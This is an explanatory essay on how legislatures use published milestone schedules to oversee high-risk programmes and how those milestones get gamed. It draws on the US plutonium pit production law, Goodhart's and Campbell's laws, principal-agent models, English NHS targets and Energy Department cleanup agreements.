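# Public Milestones as a Way to Govern High-Risk Technology, and How They Are Gamed

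## What is a milestone schedule, and why do legislatures use one?

A milestone is a named result that a programme is due to reach by a stated date, such as a first test flight, a finished building or the tenth warhead core. A milestone schedule is a published series of milestones with regular reports on which ones the programme has met. Governments have used such schedules to oversee nuclear plants, rockets, weapons, drug reviews and supercomputers. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now publish dated safety promises that are supposed to work in much the same way.

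Legislatures use milestone schedules because they fund or permit work that they cannot watch. A member of Congress who votes billions of dollars for a plutonium plant rarely sees inside it, and usually could not judge the work there anyway. The people who can judge it are employed by the agency or its contractors, and they have budgets to defend. Scholars have disagreed about how much this matters. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that expects expert agencies to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating a task means giving up control of it. The other camp sees a great deal of oversight and assumes that it is enough.

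### Police patrols and fire alarms

The usual vocabulary for oversight comes from McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for problems by holding hearings, sending auditors and inspecting a sample of what an agency does, whether or not anyone has complained. Patrols are expensive, often find nothing wrong, and may miss problems outside the sample. In fire-alarm oversight, the legislature sets up rules (disclosure duties, rights to sue, places to complain) that let outsiders spot violations and report them, and legislators act when someone reports one. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers fire alarms and has good reason to, since outsiders then bear most of the cost of looking for violations. Infrequent patrols therefore don't necessarily mean that Congress is neglecting oversight.

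In practice, committees do spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, partly because a hearing can make a chairman look good to constituents and interest groups (MacDonald and McGrath 2016). Relying on outsiders to raise the alarm is also useful only if they can see the problem.

A public schedule helps with both kinds of oversight, and the American programme to make new plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, has examples of each. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy, runs the programme. On the patrol side, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviews NNSA's large construction projects every two years because a Senate committee called for it. Because auditors can measure the projects against approved dates and costs, GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) could report that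 the cumulative overrun on projects under way rose from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion between 2023 and June 2025, and the cumulative delay from 9 years to 30.

The Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico organisation that campaigns against expanded pit production, is an example on the alarm side. Its *DOE/NNSA War Reserve (WR) pit production commitments and results at LANL* (2025) is a table with official promises in one column and finished pits in another. An outsider would need a weapons laboratory to judge the quality of a pit, but can compare a promise of ten with a result of zero without one, and allowing that comparison is most of what a schedule does for outsiders.

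### The seven parts of a milestone

A milestone that an overseer can use has seven parts.

1. The name of the result: what is to exist or happen.
2. The completion criterion: the test that decides whether the milestone counts as met.
3. The date on which the result falls due.
4. The verifier: whoever decides whether the programme satisfied the criterion. This may be the agency itself, an auditor or an outside body.
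5. The public report, from which outsiders learn what the verifier decided.
6. The rule for changes: who may move the date or soften the criterion, and what they must disclose when they do. Without one, a programme can replace its baseline (the approved dates, costs and scope) and count its lateness from the new figures, a move known as rebaselining, for which the Nunn-McCurdy law sets terms in American weapons programmes.
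7. The consequence of a miss, which can be anything from an awkward hearing to a lost budget.

The name and the date get the headlines. How much the date is worth depends on the rest.

Milestones also differ in what they record. An activity milestone records that work has begun. For example, the pit law required NNSA to start making qualification pits, the trial pieces that prove out a manufacturing process, during 2021. An output milestone records a delivered product, such as the ten stockpile-quality pits due in 2024. An outcome milestone records the intended change. The pit law offers no example, but Congress has also told NNSA to end US use of blood irradiation devices that rely on caesium chloride, a radioactive compound, by 31 December 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). NNSA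 will miss that milestone if any hospital is still using one of these devices after the deadline, even if the agency has paid for many replacements.

Legislators have understandable reasons for preferring outputs. Products are easy to count, while outcomes come late and have many causes. The price is that a count can part company with its purpose once it becomes a target, the tendency that goes by the name of Goodhart's law. When Congress revised the pit schedule in 2019, it declared a capacity of up to 80 pits a year critical to keeping the nuclear stockpile viable. JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, has since found that existing pits are ageing slowly, and Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* suggests that the finding may complicate the case for large-scale production. If old pits last long enough, a factory could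 hit every number in the law and add little to the reliability of the stockpile. (The law's supporters have other reasons for wanting the factory, flexibility among them.)

### The plutonium pit law, part by part

The United States made plutonium pits in quantity at Rocky Flats in Colorado until 1989. After that, Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico made 31 for the W88 warhead between 2007 and 2011, and regular production stopped. In December 2014 Congress set a schedule for resuming production. The schedule became section 2538a of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, and in December 2025 Congress moved it to Title 10 without changing the schedule's numbers.

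The Secretary of Energy must ensure that the weapons complex begins producing qualification pits during 2021, and then produces at least 10 "war reserve" pits during 2024, 20 during 2025, 30 during 2026 and 80 during 2030. The schedule sets no number for 2027, 2028 or 2029, so for three years an overseer has no annual target to check production against, even though required output rises from 30 pits in 2026 to 80 in 2030.

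A pit counts as complete only if it is war reserve, meaning fit for a weapon in the stockpile, and the laboratory marks each such pit with a diamond stamp. Before 2019, the last milestone required the complex only to demonstrate, during a pilot period of at least 90 days in 2027, that it could produce pits at a rate of 80 a year, or about 20 in 90 days. Congress then replaced the demonstration with actual production of 80 pits during 2030, which set the deadline three years later but required about four times as many pits.

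In December 2025 the softer word "capability" returned to the law. The current text, reproduced in U.S. Code's *Plutonium pit production capacity*, also requires the Secretary to ensure that Los Alamos has the "capability to reliably produce" at least 30 war reserve pits a year, and that a second plant, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, has the capability to produce at least 50. This is a different test from actual production. Los Alamos Study Group's *House passes requirement to build more than 200 plutonium nuclear warhead cores* (2026) reports that NNSA wrote in a draft environmental statement that actual production of as few as 10 pits a year could satisfy a requirement for the capability to make 30. The group is partisan in this dispute, but it gives a page reference. The yearly production numbers remain in the law alongside the new wording.

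The verifier is the weakest part. By 1 March each year through 2030, the Secretary of Energy must certify to the congressional defence committees and the Secretary of Defense that his department's programmes and budget will enable the complex to meet the schedule. So the head of the department that does the work also vouches for it, and what he vouches for is a forecast. Nothing in the section obliges anyone to certify how many pits came off the line the year before. Congress knows how to write this differently. In a 2022 law on research into pit ageing, it required NNSA to certify by October 2031 *whether* the agency had reached its milestones and, if not, to give reasons and new dates, and it told the agency to seek an assessment from JASON along the way. An older schedule in the U.S. Code, for a plant to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel, likewise called for a yearly certification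 of whether or not the production objective could be met. (Good drafting did not save that plant. NNSA is building the Savannah River pit factory out of its partially constructed shell.)

The certification goes to committees, not to the public. A rule added in 2021 requires NNSA to send Congress a yearly report on planned production at the two plants and explain any change from the previous year's goals. This requirement begins only when the first of the two construction projects has an approved performance baseline. Only Congress can change the numbers in the statute itself.

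If the Secretary does not certify by 1 March, the chairman of the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates between the defence and energy departments, must send the committees a plan for meeting the schedule by 1 May. The plan must identify resources elsewhere in the Department of Energy that should go to pits instead. This is clever, at least on paper, because it gives the rest of the department a reason to care whether the pit programme is on time. A separate clause bars NNSA from expanding ARIES, a process for dismantling surplus pits that occupies space in the same Los Alamos building, until it certifies a base capability of 30 pits a year there. But missing a yearly production target does not in itself trigger any consequence. By contrast, a Senate bill of 2026, also in the Congressional Research Service's summary, would restrict the NNSA administrator's travel money until the agency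 meets certain milestones at two other facilities.

Leone (2021) reports in *NNSA Can't Make 80-Pit Production Deadline, Acting Administrator Says* that the department gave its certification in December 2020. Six months later Charles Verdon, then the acting head of NNSA, told a House subcommittee that 80 pits in 2030 was "not going to be achievable", because the Savannah River plant was running up to five years late. The delay came to light in a construction review that the site finished after the certification went to Congress. Congressional aides said that the 1 May date had passed without a plan from the Council and that they had received no list of programmes to cut, so the required consequence did not follow, at least in that first year.

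### Required and actual production

NNSA does not publish the number of pits it makes. What is public is set out below.

| Year | War reserve pits required | Publicly known result or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | At least 10 | One, in October |
| 2025 | At least 20 | No count; the laboratory's director says it met or exceeded its objectives |
| 2026 | At least 30 | No count; the laboratory is working towards 30 a year by 2028 |
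| 2030 | At least 80 | NNSA said in 2021 that it could not reach this; the second plant is due in 2035 |

The single known pit, for the W87-1 missile warhead, is enough to settle 2024 on one reading of the law. The text has "during 2024" and does not specify a calendar or a fiscal year. The Washington Times (2025) takes it to mean the fiscal year, and fiscal 2024 ended on 30 September, before the first war reserve pit existed. On that reading the result was zero out of ten. On the calendar reading, the laboratory would have had to follow its first pit with nine more in under three months, and nobody has claimed that it did. (The Los Alamos Study Group credits the October pit to fiscal 2024, which looks like a slip in the agency's favour.)

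The evidence for 2025 is indirect. When the newspaper asked whether NNSA had met the legal requirement, a spokesman declined to answer, citing classification. In *Director says LANL exceeds pit production objectives* (Salem, 2026), Los Alamos director Thom Mason explains that anyone who added up the yearly totals would know how many W87-1 warheads exist. This is a fair reason not to publish a count, but a weaker reason not to give a yes or no, since Congress has already published the thresholds and an answer would reveal only whether the laboratory had met one.

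Other official remarks suggest a shortfall. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that Los Alamos had "just begun" production, according to Salem (2026), in *EnergySec*, which is hard to reconcile with 20 finished pits in 2025. He also gave a goal of 100 pits in total during the current administration, fewer than the 110 that would come from meeting the statutory numbers for 2025 and 2026 and then making 30 a year for two more years. An NNSA draft environmental statement describes existing manufacturing capability as "insufficient to meet current production requirements", according to a press report reproduced by Los Alamos Study Group.

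There is little doubt that the 2030 target will be missed. The Savannah River plant is supposed to supply 50 of the 80 pits, but Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* cites a February 2026 GAO estimate that the plant will be completed by September 2035, at a cost of over $22 billion. NNSA's aim has softened to match. The law requires 80 pits to be produced "during 2030", but by July 2026 the Congressional Research Service was describing the aim as the capacity to produce 80 a year "as close to 2030 as possible".

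### What the schedule gave Congress

Congress still benefited a good deal from the target. Verdon's admission came nine years before the deadline, which left plenty of time to change the plan or the budget. A lawmaker quoted in Defense Daily's *New Study Finds NNSA Pit Strategy Unlikely to Meet Production Deadline* also told a hearing that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, had found that none of the options NNSA had analysed could be expected to yield 80 pits a year by 2030. A study can reach such a finding only if someone has first set a number and a year. The annual certification, the part of the law meant to produce the warning, however, was still positive six months before the agency gave up on the target.

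Fixed numbers also make it possible to compare statements over time. In June 2021 NNSA put the cost of the Savannah River plant at about $11 billion and expected it to start contributing its 50 pits a year between 2032 and 2035. GAO later gave twice that cost and a date of 2035. Verdon was also "highly confident" in 2021 that Los Alamos would make 30 pits a year starting in 2026. In January 2026 the laboratory's deputy director for weapons said that it was ahead of schedule to make 30 a year by 2028. Both men may have been sincere, but the statutory deadline is 2026, so the 2028 target is two years later than the law requires.

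A missed date also gives legislators a reason to question officials at a hearing, though they may not get an answer. The Congressional Research Service lists five hearings in April and May 2026 at which members of Congress pressed NNSA officials on pit production. At one of them, Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrat on the House energy and water subcommittee, read out GAO's overrun figures and asked when Congress would get a full life-cycle cost estimate. An earlier GAO review had already found that NNSA had neither a comprehensive cost estimate nor a schedule covering all the work needed to reach 80 pits a year. In December 2023 Congress ordered the agency to manage the programme by GAO's best practices within 570 days, a deadline that passed in July 2025. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) lists both the schedule and the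 cost estimate among the recommendations that NNSA had not fully addressed as of December 2025.

Congress cannot tell from any of this whether a reported result is true. It needs a verifier who has access to the work and some independence from the people doing it, and secrecy makes one harder to find. Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outside groups to alert Congress, barely works here because those groups can see the promises in the pit law but not the results. They have had to sue for documents. *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study* (Horwath, 2026) reports that Nuclear Watch New Mexico sued in federal court in August 2026 to obtain a study of production at both sites. Members of the defence committees may well know how many pits have been made, since NNSA's yearly stockpile plan has come with a classified annex. But that figure would still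 come from NNSA, and independent reviewers are the obvious people to check it. The Department of Energy and NNSA are now limiting independent reviews of their projects and giving contractors more authority. GAO (2026) warned in July that these changes could lower confidence in cost estimates and delay the discovery of performance problems.

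## Why can a milestone be met while the goal is missed?

Even if Congress got an exact, independent count of finished pits, members might learn little from it about whether the country had a dependable pit factory, because people change how they work once their budget depends on a number. Economists and psychologists described this effect in the 1970s, and later writers have worked out fairly precisely how it happens.

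### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Charles Goodhart, a British monetary economist, joined the Bank of England in 1968. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls helping to show that the amount of money in the British economy followed incomes and interest rates quite closely. The Bank used this finding as one reason to end its direct limits on bank lending in 1971, since it could control money through interest rates if the relationship was stable. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, grew far faster than the relationship implied. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the growth to the 1971 change. Banks that were now free to compete offered much better interest rates on deposits, which increased broad money. A narrower measure of money still followed its earlier pattern. Similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and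 Goodhart noticed that the worst failure was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

Charles Goodhart stated his law in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for the Reserve Bank of Australia's conference in Sydney in July 1975. The law is that "whenever a government seeks to rely on a previously observed statistical regularity" for control, the regularity will collapse. This original version is more useful for thinking about milestones than the broader one people now usually quote, because it starts from a relationship that did hold. For example, a first test flight is good evidence that a rocket is nearly finished so long as engineers fly when they think it is ready. If a law requires a flight by June, they may fly to meet the deadline even if they don't think the rocket is ready.

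Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, arrived at a similar law at about the same time. Campbell's law is that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Goodhart's banks had only made an indicator useless, whereas Campbell also worried about damage to the work being measured.

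One of his examples resembles a dispute over a completion criterion. In Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, contractors taught disadvantaged children for fees that depended on gains in test scores. They taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator caught the contractors, they replied that they had delivered the agreed goal of a higher score on that test.

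### Four ways for a milestone to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the effect into four. They describe it as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, meaning whatever stands in for the goal. A milestone is a proxy in this sense. (The milestone examples below are hypothetical.)

The regressional variant can occur without any bad behaviour, because anyone who selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. Suppose a space agency funds whichever of ten firms reaches its first test flight soonest. The winner is probably good, but it probably also had some luck, such as fair weather and no stuck valves. If half of the variation in flight dates comes from luck, then a firm that flew six months ahead of the average is, on a simple statistical estimate, only about three months better than average, and the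 agency should expect its lead to shrink by the next milestone. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, suggests that this is the easiest variant to counter, since an overseer can allow for luck in advance.

Extremal failures are harder to anticipate. They happen when pressure pushes a programme outside the range in which the milestone tracked the goal. Among launch crews that take between 60 and 90 days to prepare a rocket, the faster ones may well be better organised. But nobody has prepared one in 20 days, and a crew ordered to do so may have to skip inspections.

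The harm done by pressure to meet a milestone depends on how far the milestone can diverge from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between the measure and the goal, or roughly on how common very large discrepancies are. Extra pressure may simply be wasted if a hurried milestone can conceal at most a few weeks of unfinished work, but it may leave the programme worse off than no pressure would if the milestone can occasionally conceal a defect that destroys the vehicle.

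In the causal variant, the overseer's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) restates the idea that the two are correlated but neither causes the other, so changing one may not change the other. For example, well-run programmes tend to hold their final design review early because their designs are finished early. If a legislature notices this and orders every programme to hold its review by March, the reviews will happen on time, but the designs will be no more finished than before.

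The adversarial variant can occur only when an agent's goals differ from the overseer's. A contractor that earns a bonus for each completed stage has a reason to call a stage complete when it isn't. The same temptation has arisen with nuclear cleanup dates and warship deliveries.

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections are fair, at least for milestones. "Adversarial" covers both an engineer who fakes a test result and a manager who quietly moves staff from inspection to assembly, although an auditor would need quite different evidence to catch each of them. The relationship Goodhart described failed because banks changed their behavior, and chance played little part.

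### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

Scholars of public administration have more precise terms for gaming, which means improving a reported result without equally improving what it is supposed to measure. Many of these terms come from studies of the Soviet Union, where planners set production targets for state enterprises for some 60 years. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) examined whether three problems from the Soviet system also occurred in the English health service.

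Ratchet effects arise when planners base next year's target on this year's result. Managers who expect to still be in their jobs next year then have a reason not to exceed the target by much. Bevan and Hood quote a remark about Soviet industry, that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Similarly, if a weapons laboratory made 45 pits against a target of 30, Congress might raise the target to 45 in its next bill. The pit law is less prone to this than many schemes because Congress set its targets years in advance.

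A single pass mark creates threshold effects. Units below the mark have to improve, but units above it gain nothing from exceeding it and can let their performance slip, so results crowd towards the mark from both sides. For a milestone, the mark is often a date. A team that could finish in March may see little point in finishing before the June deadline, especially if other work is waiting. The obvious remedy is to base each unit's target on its own past performance, but that makes the ratchet effect worse. The obvious remedy for the ratchet effect is to set one target for everybody, which makes threshold effects worse.

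Output distortion means hitting the target at the expense of something important that nobody measures. Soviet factories usually sacrificed quality. A major English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. A parliamentary committee heard that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and that the true figure was probably higher.

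Bevan and Hood point out that when a unit reports that it has met its target, an overseer can't tell which of four things has happened. The unit's work may be fine, both measured and unmeasured. The measured work may be fine while unmeasured work has become unacceptably bad. Staff may have met the target by doing something that defeats the target's purpose. Or the unit may have missed the target and altered the data.

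Whether this matters depends on how many people are willing to game. Bevan and Hood think many of those who do are "reactive gamers", who broadly share the overseer's aims but will game the system if they have a reason and an opportunity. When the government told family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, many practices stopped taking bookings more than 48 hours ahead. Presumably few of those doctors opposed the aim of helping patients see a doctor. Bevan and Hood also suspect that gaming spreads, because people who report their results honestly learn that it puts them at a disadvantage.

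### Why unmeasured work loses out

Economists can derive output distortion from ordinary choices about how to spend time, without assuming dishonesty. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employer (the principal) who wants several things from a worker (the agent) but can measure only some of them. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Supporters of such schemes expect the teacher to work harder, while critics expect the teacher to stop teaching creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

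In the two-task version of the model, the agent chooses an amount of effort for each task and bears a personal cost C that depends on both. The principal sees a noisy measure of the first task and nothing of the second, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. When the agent puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate for the two parties together is

α = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·σ²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

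Here B1 and B2 are the value to the principal of a little more effort on each task. C11 and C22 are the rates at which each task becomes more costly as the agent does more of it, and C12 is how much work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other. r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measure.

The top line, which is the main result, takes the value of the measured task and subtracts the damage that rewarding it does to the unmeasured one. If the tasks compete for the agent's time, C12 is positive and the best reward is smaller. It can fall to zero or below even if the measured task is valuable and its measure is perfect. If doing one task makes the other easier, C12 is negative and the principal should reward the measured task more strongly. So deciding how strongly to reward a milestone requires knowing what else the same people are supposed to be doing,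 as well as how well the milestone can be measured.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to deadlines in building contracts. Contracts for commercial buildings often reward builders for finishing on time, but contracts for home remodelling seldom do, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. They attribute the difference to commercial construction being more standardised, which lets the buyer specify and check quality. A homeowner can't easily measure attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without these, and the builder can freely shift time between them and finishing quickly, the best contract pays a flat price with no bonus for punctuality.

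In Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof, builders will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide that time, so the owner can ask for a sensible mix. Any bonus for speed, however small, gives them a reason to put all of their time into speed. Real builders are less extreme, since few people can swap one kind of work for another without extra effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that there is a rival explanation, since homeowners often change the design midway and a completion clause would then lapse. Legislatures and agencies also often change designs midway.

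### A worked example

The following example is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers describe no real programme. A programme divides its effort between a milestone that overseers measure (e1) and safety work that they do not (e2). It chooses the two amounts to maximise

b·e1 + m(e1 + e2) − ½(e1² + e2²) − k·e1·e2

Here b is the pressure to meet the milestone, and m is how much the staff care about the goal, which applies equally to both kinds of work. The term k is how much the two tasks compete, for instance because the same engineers do both. The squared terms make each further unit of effort more tiring than the last.

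At the best choice, a little more of either task brings no net gain. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

b + m − e1 − k·e2 = 0

m − e2 − k·e1 = 0

The second equation rearranges to e2 = m − k·e1. Putting that into the first and collecting terms gives

e1 = m/(1 + k) + b/(1 − k²)

e2 = m/(1 + k) − k·b/(1 − k²)

When k is between 0 and 1, more pressure increases milestone work (e1) and reduces safety work (e2). With m = 1 and k = 0.5, each extra unit of pressure raises e1 by 1.33 and lowers e2 by 0.67. Suppose the goal is worth e1 × e2, so that an unsafe machine and an unfinished one are both worth nothing.

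| Pressure (b) | Milestone work (e1) | Safety work (e2) | Total effort | Value of the goal (e1 × e2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

A little pressure raises the value of the goal, which peaks at b = 0.25, returns to its starting level at b = 0.5 and falls to zero at b = 1. The milestone figure and total effort both rise all the way down the table, so an overseer would be pleased by the progress reports and, on a site visit, would find people working harder than ever.

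This result depends heavily on the assumption that the tasks compete. If k is 0, safety work stays at 1 however hard the overseer presses, and the goal gains steadily from pressure. If k is negative, pressure raises both kinds of work. The result depends just as much on how the goal combines the tasks. If the goal's value were e1 + e2, more pressure would always be better over the range in the table. If its value were the smaller of the two, as with a chain that fails at its weakest link, any pressure would do harm.

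The example also holds m fixed. Staff do safety work only because they care about the goal, and if pressure weakened that care, e2 would fall faster than the table shows. The result also depends on overseers being unable to see e2. If they could measure it and pressed equally on both tasks, then at b = 1 the programme would put 1.33 into each and the goal would be worth 1.78. The example does not cover false reports, because e1 is real work on a real milestone. Whether dangerous programmes have a large k is an empirical question, which investigators had to consider after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

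### Gaming under the English health targets

The best-known attempt to measure gaming comes from the English National Health Service (NHS). From 2001, the Department of Health gave each NHS trust, the body that runs a hospital or ambulance service, a public rating of up to three stars. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target, a few of which were designated key. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", managers of failing trusts risked public shame and dismissal.

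Reported performance improved a great deal. The share of patients spending more than four hours in hospital emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. Ambulance services had been under a target since 1996 to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, yet in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. After the same target became a key part of the star ratings, so that missing it had a consequence, the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent within a year. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which didn't use star ratings, provide a rough comparison. In March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10 to 22 per cent of waiting patients in the other three countries.

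Some of the improvement was false. When ambulance response times are recorded accurately, the number of calls declines unevenly around eight minutes, with no abrupt change at eight minutes itself. Some services instead showed a spike at eight minutes and a shortage of times just above it, which strongly suggests that staff had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to meet the target. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, found evidence of such "corrected" times in a third of ambulance trusts. The definitions also left room for less obvious adjustments. Services disagreed about when the clock started, and the share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent.

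Waiting lists had similar problems. The National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, though junior staff made some of the adjustments by following a faulty procedure. In spot checks at 41 trusts, the Audit Commission found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Taking the studies together, Bevan and Hood put the share of units that gamed at between 7 and 33 per cent. That range comes from a handful of inquiries into different targets and is not a national rate. Nobody audited the data systematically, and Bevan and Hood, who call this gap the "audit hole", suggest that ministers may have preferred not to look.

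Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, judged the four-hour target for emergency departments much more favourably. Using data from all 155 hospital trusts in England, they found dramatic improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006. They also tested for the harmful side effects that other writers had predicted and found no evidence for any of them. An earlier version of the paper distinguishes two kinds of side effect: effort substitution, where staff neglect work that nobody measures, and gaming in the narrow sense, where they make measured performance look better than it is.

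### Why both findings can stand

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bevan and Hood collected cases, mostly from inspectors and auditors, and showed that a significant minority of trusts had gamed one target or another by 2004. Kelman and Friedman looked for the effects of one target across every hospital trust, mostly in later years. A minority of trusts can game a target without changing the national result much. A statistical test can also miss harm that nobody recorded, and gaming is often an attempt to keep things out of the records.

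The targets also differed, as the multitask model would predict. An ambulance service reported its own response times, so it could improve them by editing a number. Emergency departments could cheat too, and Bevan and Hood list tricks such as keeping patients outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them in time, or putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. But the simplest way to get a patient out within four hours is often to treat them in that time. Doing so may also free staff and space for the next patient, so the measured and unmeasured tasks would compete less and k would be small or even negative. This mechanism is a guess, but it fits the absence of side effects in Kelman and Friedman's data.

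It also suggests some caution about bunching, the most commonly cited evidence of gaming. The King's Fund, a British health think tank, reports a 2009 analysis in which 66 per cent of emergency patients who went on to a hospital ward left the emergency department in the last ten minutes before the deadline, compared with 21 per cent of all patients. Some of those departures may have been moves from one corridor to another. Others probably happened because the approaching deadline prompted staff to find a bed, which is what the target was for. A spike in the records shows that people responded to the deadline, but finding out how takes an inspection. Bevan and Hood count bringing in extra staff for the measurement period as gaming, yet the patients who came that week were seen sooner.

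Some doubts about the favourable verdict remain. Official figures for 2004–05 recorded 96 per cent of patients leaving emergency departments within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had. Patients may misremember, but 19 points is a large gap. A later study by the economist Graham Cookson, as summarised by the British health-economics organisation OHE, found output distortion: NHS waiting-time targets cut waits but worsened other measures of quality, including the rate at which patients had to return to hospital. Kelman and Friedman's result is therefore good evidence that a hard target can work without the predicted damage, but weaker evidence that the English waiting targets as a whole did no damage.

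In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, published in the *British Medical Journal*, Bevan (2009) answered no and argued that targets had brought real improvements in care. His earlier paper with Hood proposed regularly auditing the data behind the ratings and making inspections less predictable, much as drivers may know where a speed camera stands but not whether it is switched on. An overseer could likewise publish a milestone's date and completion criterion but not reveal which test records an inspector will ask to see. Bevan and Hood also wanted inspectors to visit in person, partly because staff talk to them. In American and Australian nursing homes, they note, an inspection rarely passes without an employee giving the inspectors a useful tip.

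## How do programmes report milestones as met when the work is late or unfinished?

A programme that is about to miss a milestone can usually report it as met without falsifying any figures. It can agree a later date before the original one arrives, or deliver less than it first promised and call that complete. Outright falsification does happen, however, and some English ambulance services met their target by falsifying response times.

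Both moves can also be sensible, because engineers learn as they work and legislatures cut budgets. This makes them harder to police than falsified records. To judge a change, an overseer has to know the original promise, and programmes don't always keep it on file.

### Moving the date: the nuclear-waste cleanup

American weapons plants left radioactive waste in tanks, trenches and groundwater. The Department of Energy's Office of Environmental Management has run the cleanup since 1989, mostly under agreements with the Environmental Protection Agency and state regulators. These agreements set the milestones. GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (2019) counted 72 agreements and hundreds of milestones across 16 sites. The programme was spending roughly $6 billion a year and faced nearly $500 billion in future costs.

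On paper, this arrangement is stronger than the pit law. A regulator outside the department must approve any change of date, and the agreements may impose penalties for missed dates. An "enforceable" milestone has a fixed, mandatory due date, subject to Congress providing the money.

GAO had trouble even counting the milestones. It asked both headquarters and four of the sites how many enforceable milestones were due in fiscal years 2018 to 2020.

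| Site | Count from headquarters | Count from the site |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford | 57 | 178 |
| Idaho | 11 | 12 |
| Los Alamos | 24 | 38 |
| Savannah River | 43 | 79 |
| Total | 135 | 307 |

Headquarters mainly wanted to track work that removes, treats or disposes of waste. Savannah River's agreement does not distinguish this work from paperwork, so its 79 milestones included items such as revisions to cleanup reports. The office had no standard definition of a milestone and no rule on how often sites should update their entries. The milestones for a major construction project at Savannah River came from a separate permit and appeared on neither list, so neither showed that the project's agreed start date had slipped.

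Sites hardly ever missed a milestone. Officials at Hanford, a former plutonium plant in Washington State, told GAO that they had completed more than 1,300 since 1989 and missed 62. At Savannah River, neither department nor state officials could recall a single miss among thousands. When a milestone was at risk, the site and its regulator usually agreed a new date before the old one arrived. A renegotiated milestone does not count as missed, so no penalty follows. Nobody could say exactly how often this had happened, because sites didn't have to keep a record of the original date once they had changed it. The number of misses therefore reflects how often the two sides failed to agree on a new date, and is a poor guide to how late the work was.

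Congress was also poorly informed. A law for fiscal 2011 required the office to submit a yearly plan showing whether it would meet each enforceable milestone at certain sites and, if not, why. By September 2018 it had submitted two, in 2012 and 2017. The 2012 plan listed 218 milestones and forecast that four might be late, while the 2017 plan listed 154 and forecast one. GAO compared the plans and found 14 milestones that appeared in both under the same name but had later dates in the second, which did not indicate that the dates had changed. The date for substantially completing a plant to treat Hanford's less radioactive tank waste had moved from the end of 2014 to the end of 2020. Another Hanford milestone, which required the site only to "initiate discussions" about wells, had moved from June 2013 to June 2018. There may have been more than 14, because GAO could match only milestones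 that had kept their names.

Of a milestone's seven parts, the rule for changes failed here. The agreements settled who could approve a new date but did not require anyone to disclose the old one. In this simplest form of rebaselining, a site that was five years late in 2017 could appear exactly on schedule in the plan that Congress received.

### Why some dates should move

The department told GAO that it cannot postpone a milestone without approval from federal and state regulators, and GAO accepted this. Regulators have not always accepted delays. Washington State has sued over missed milestones at Hanford, and three court decrees followed.

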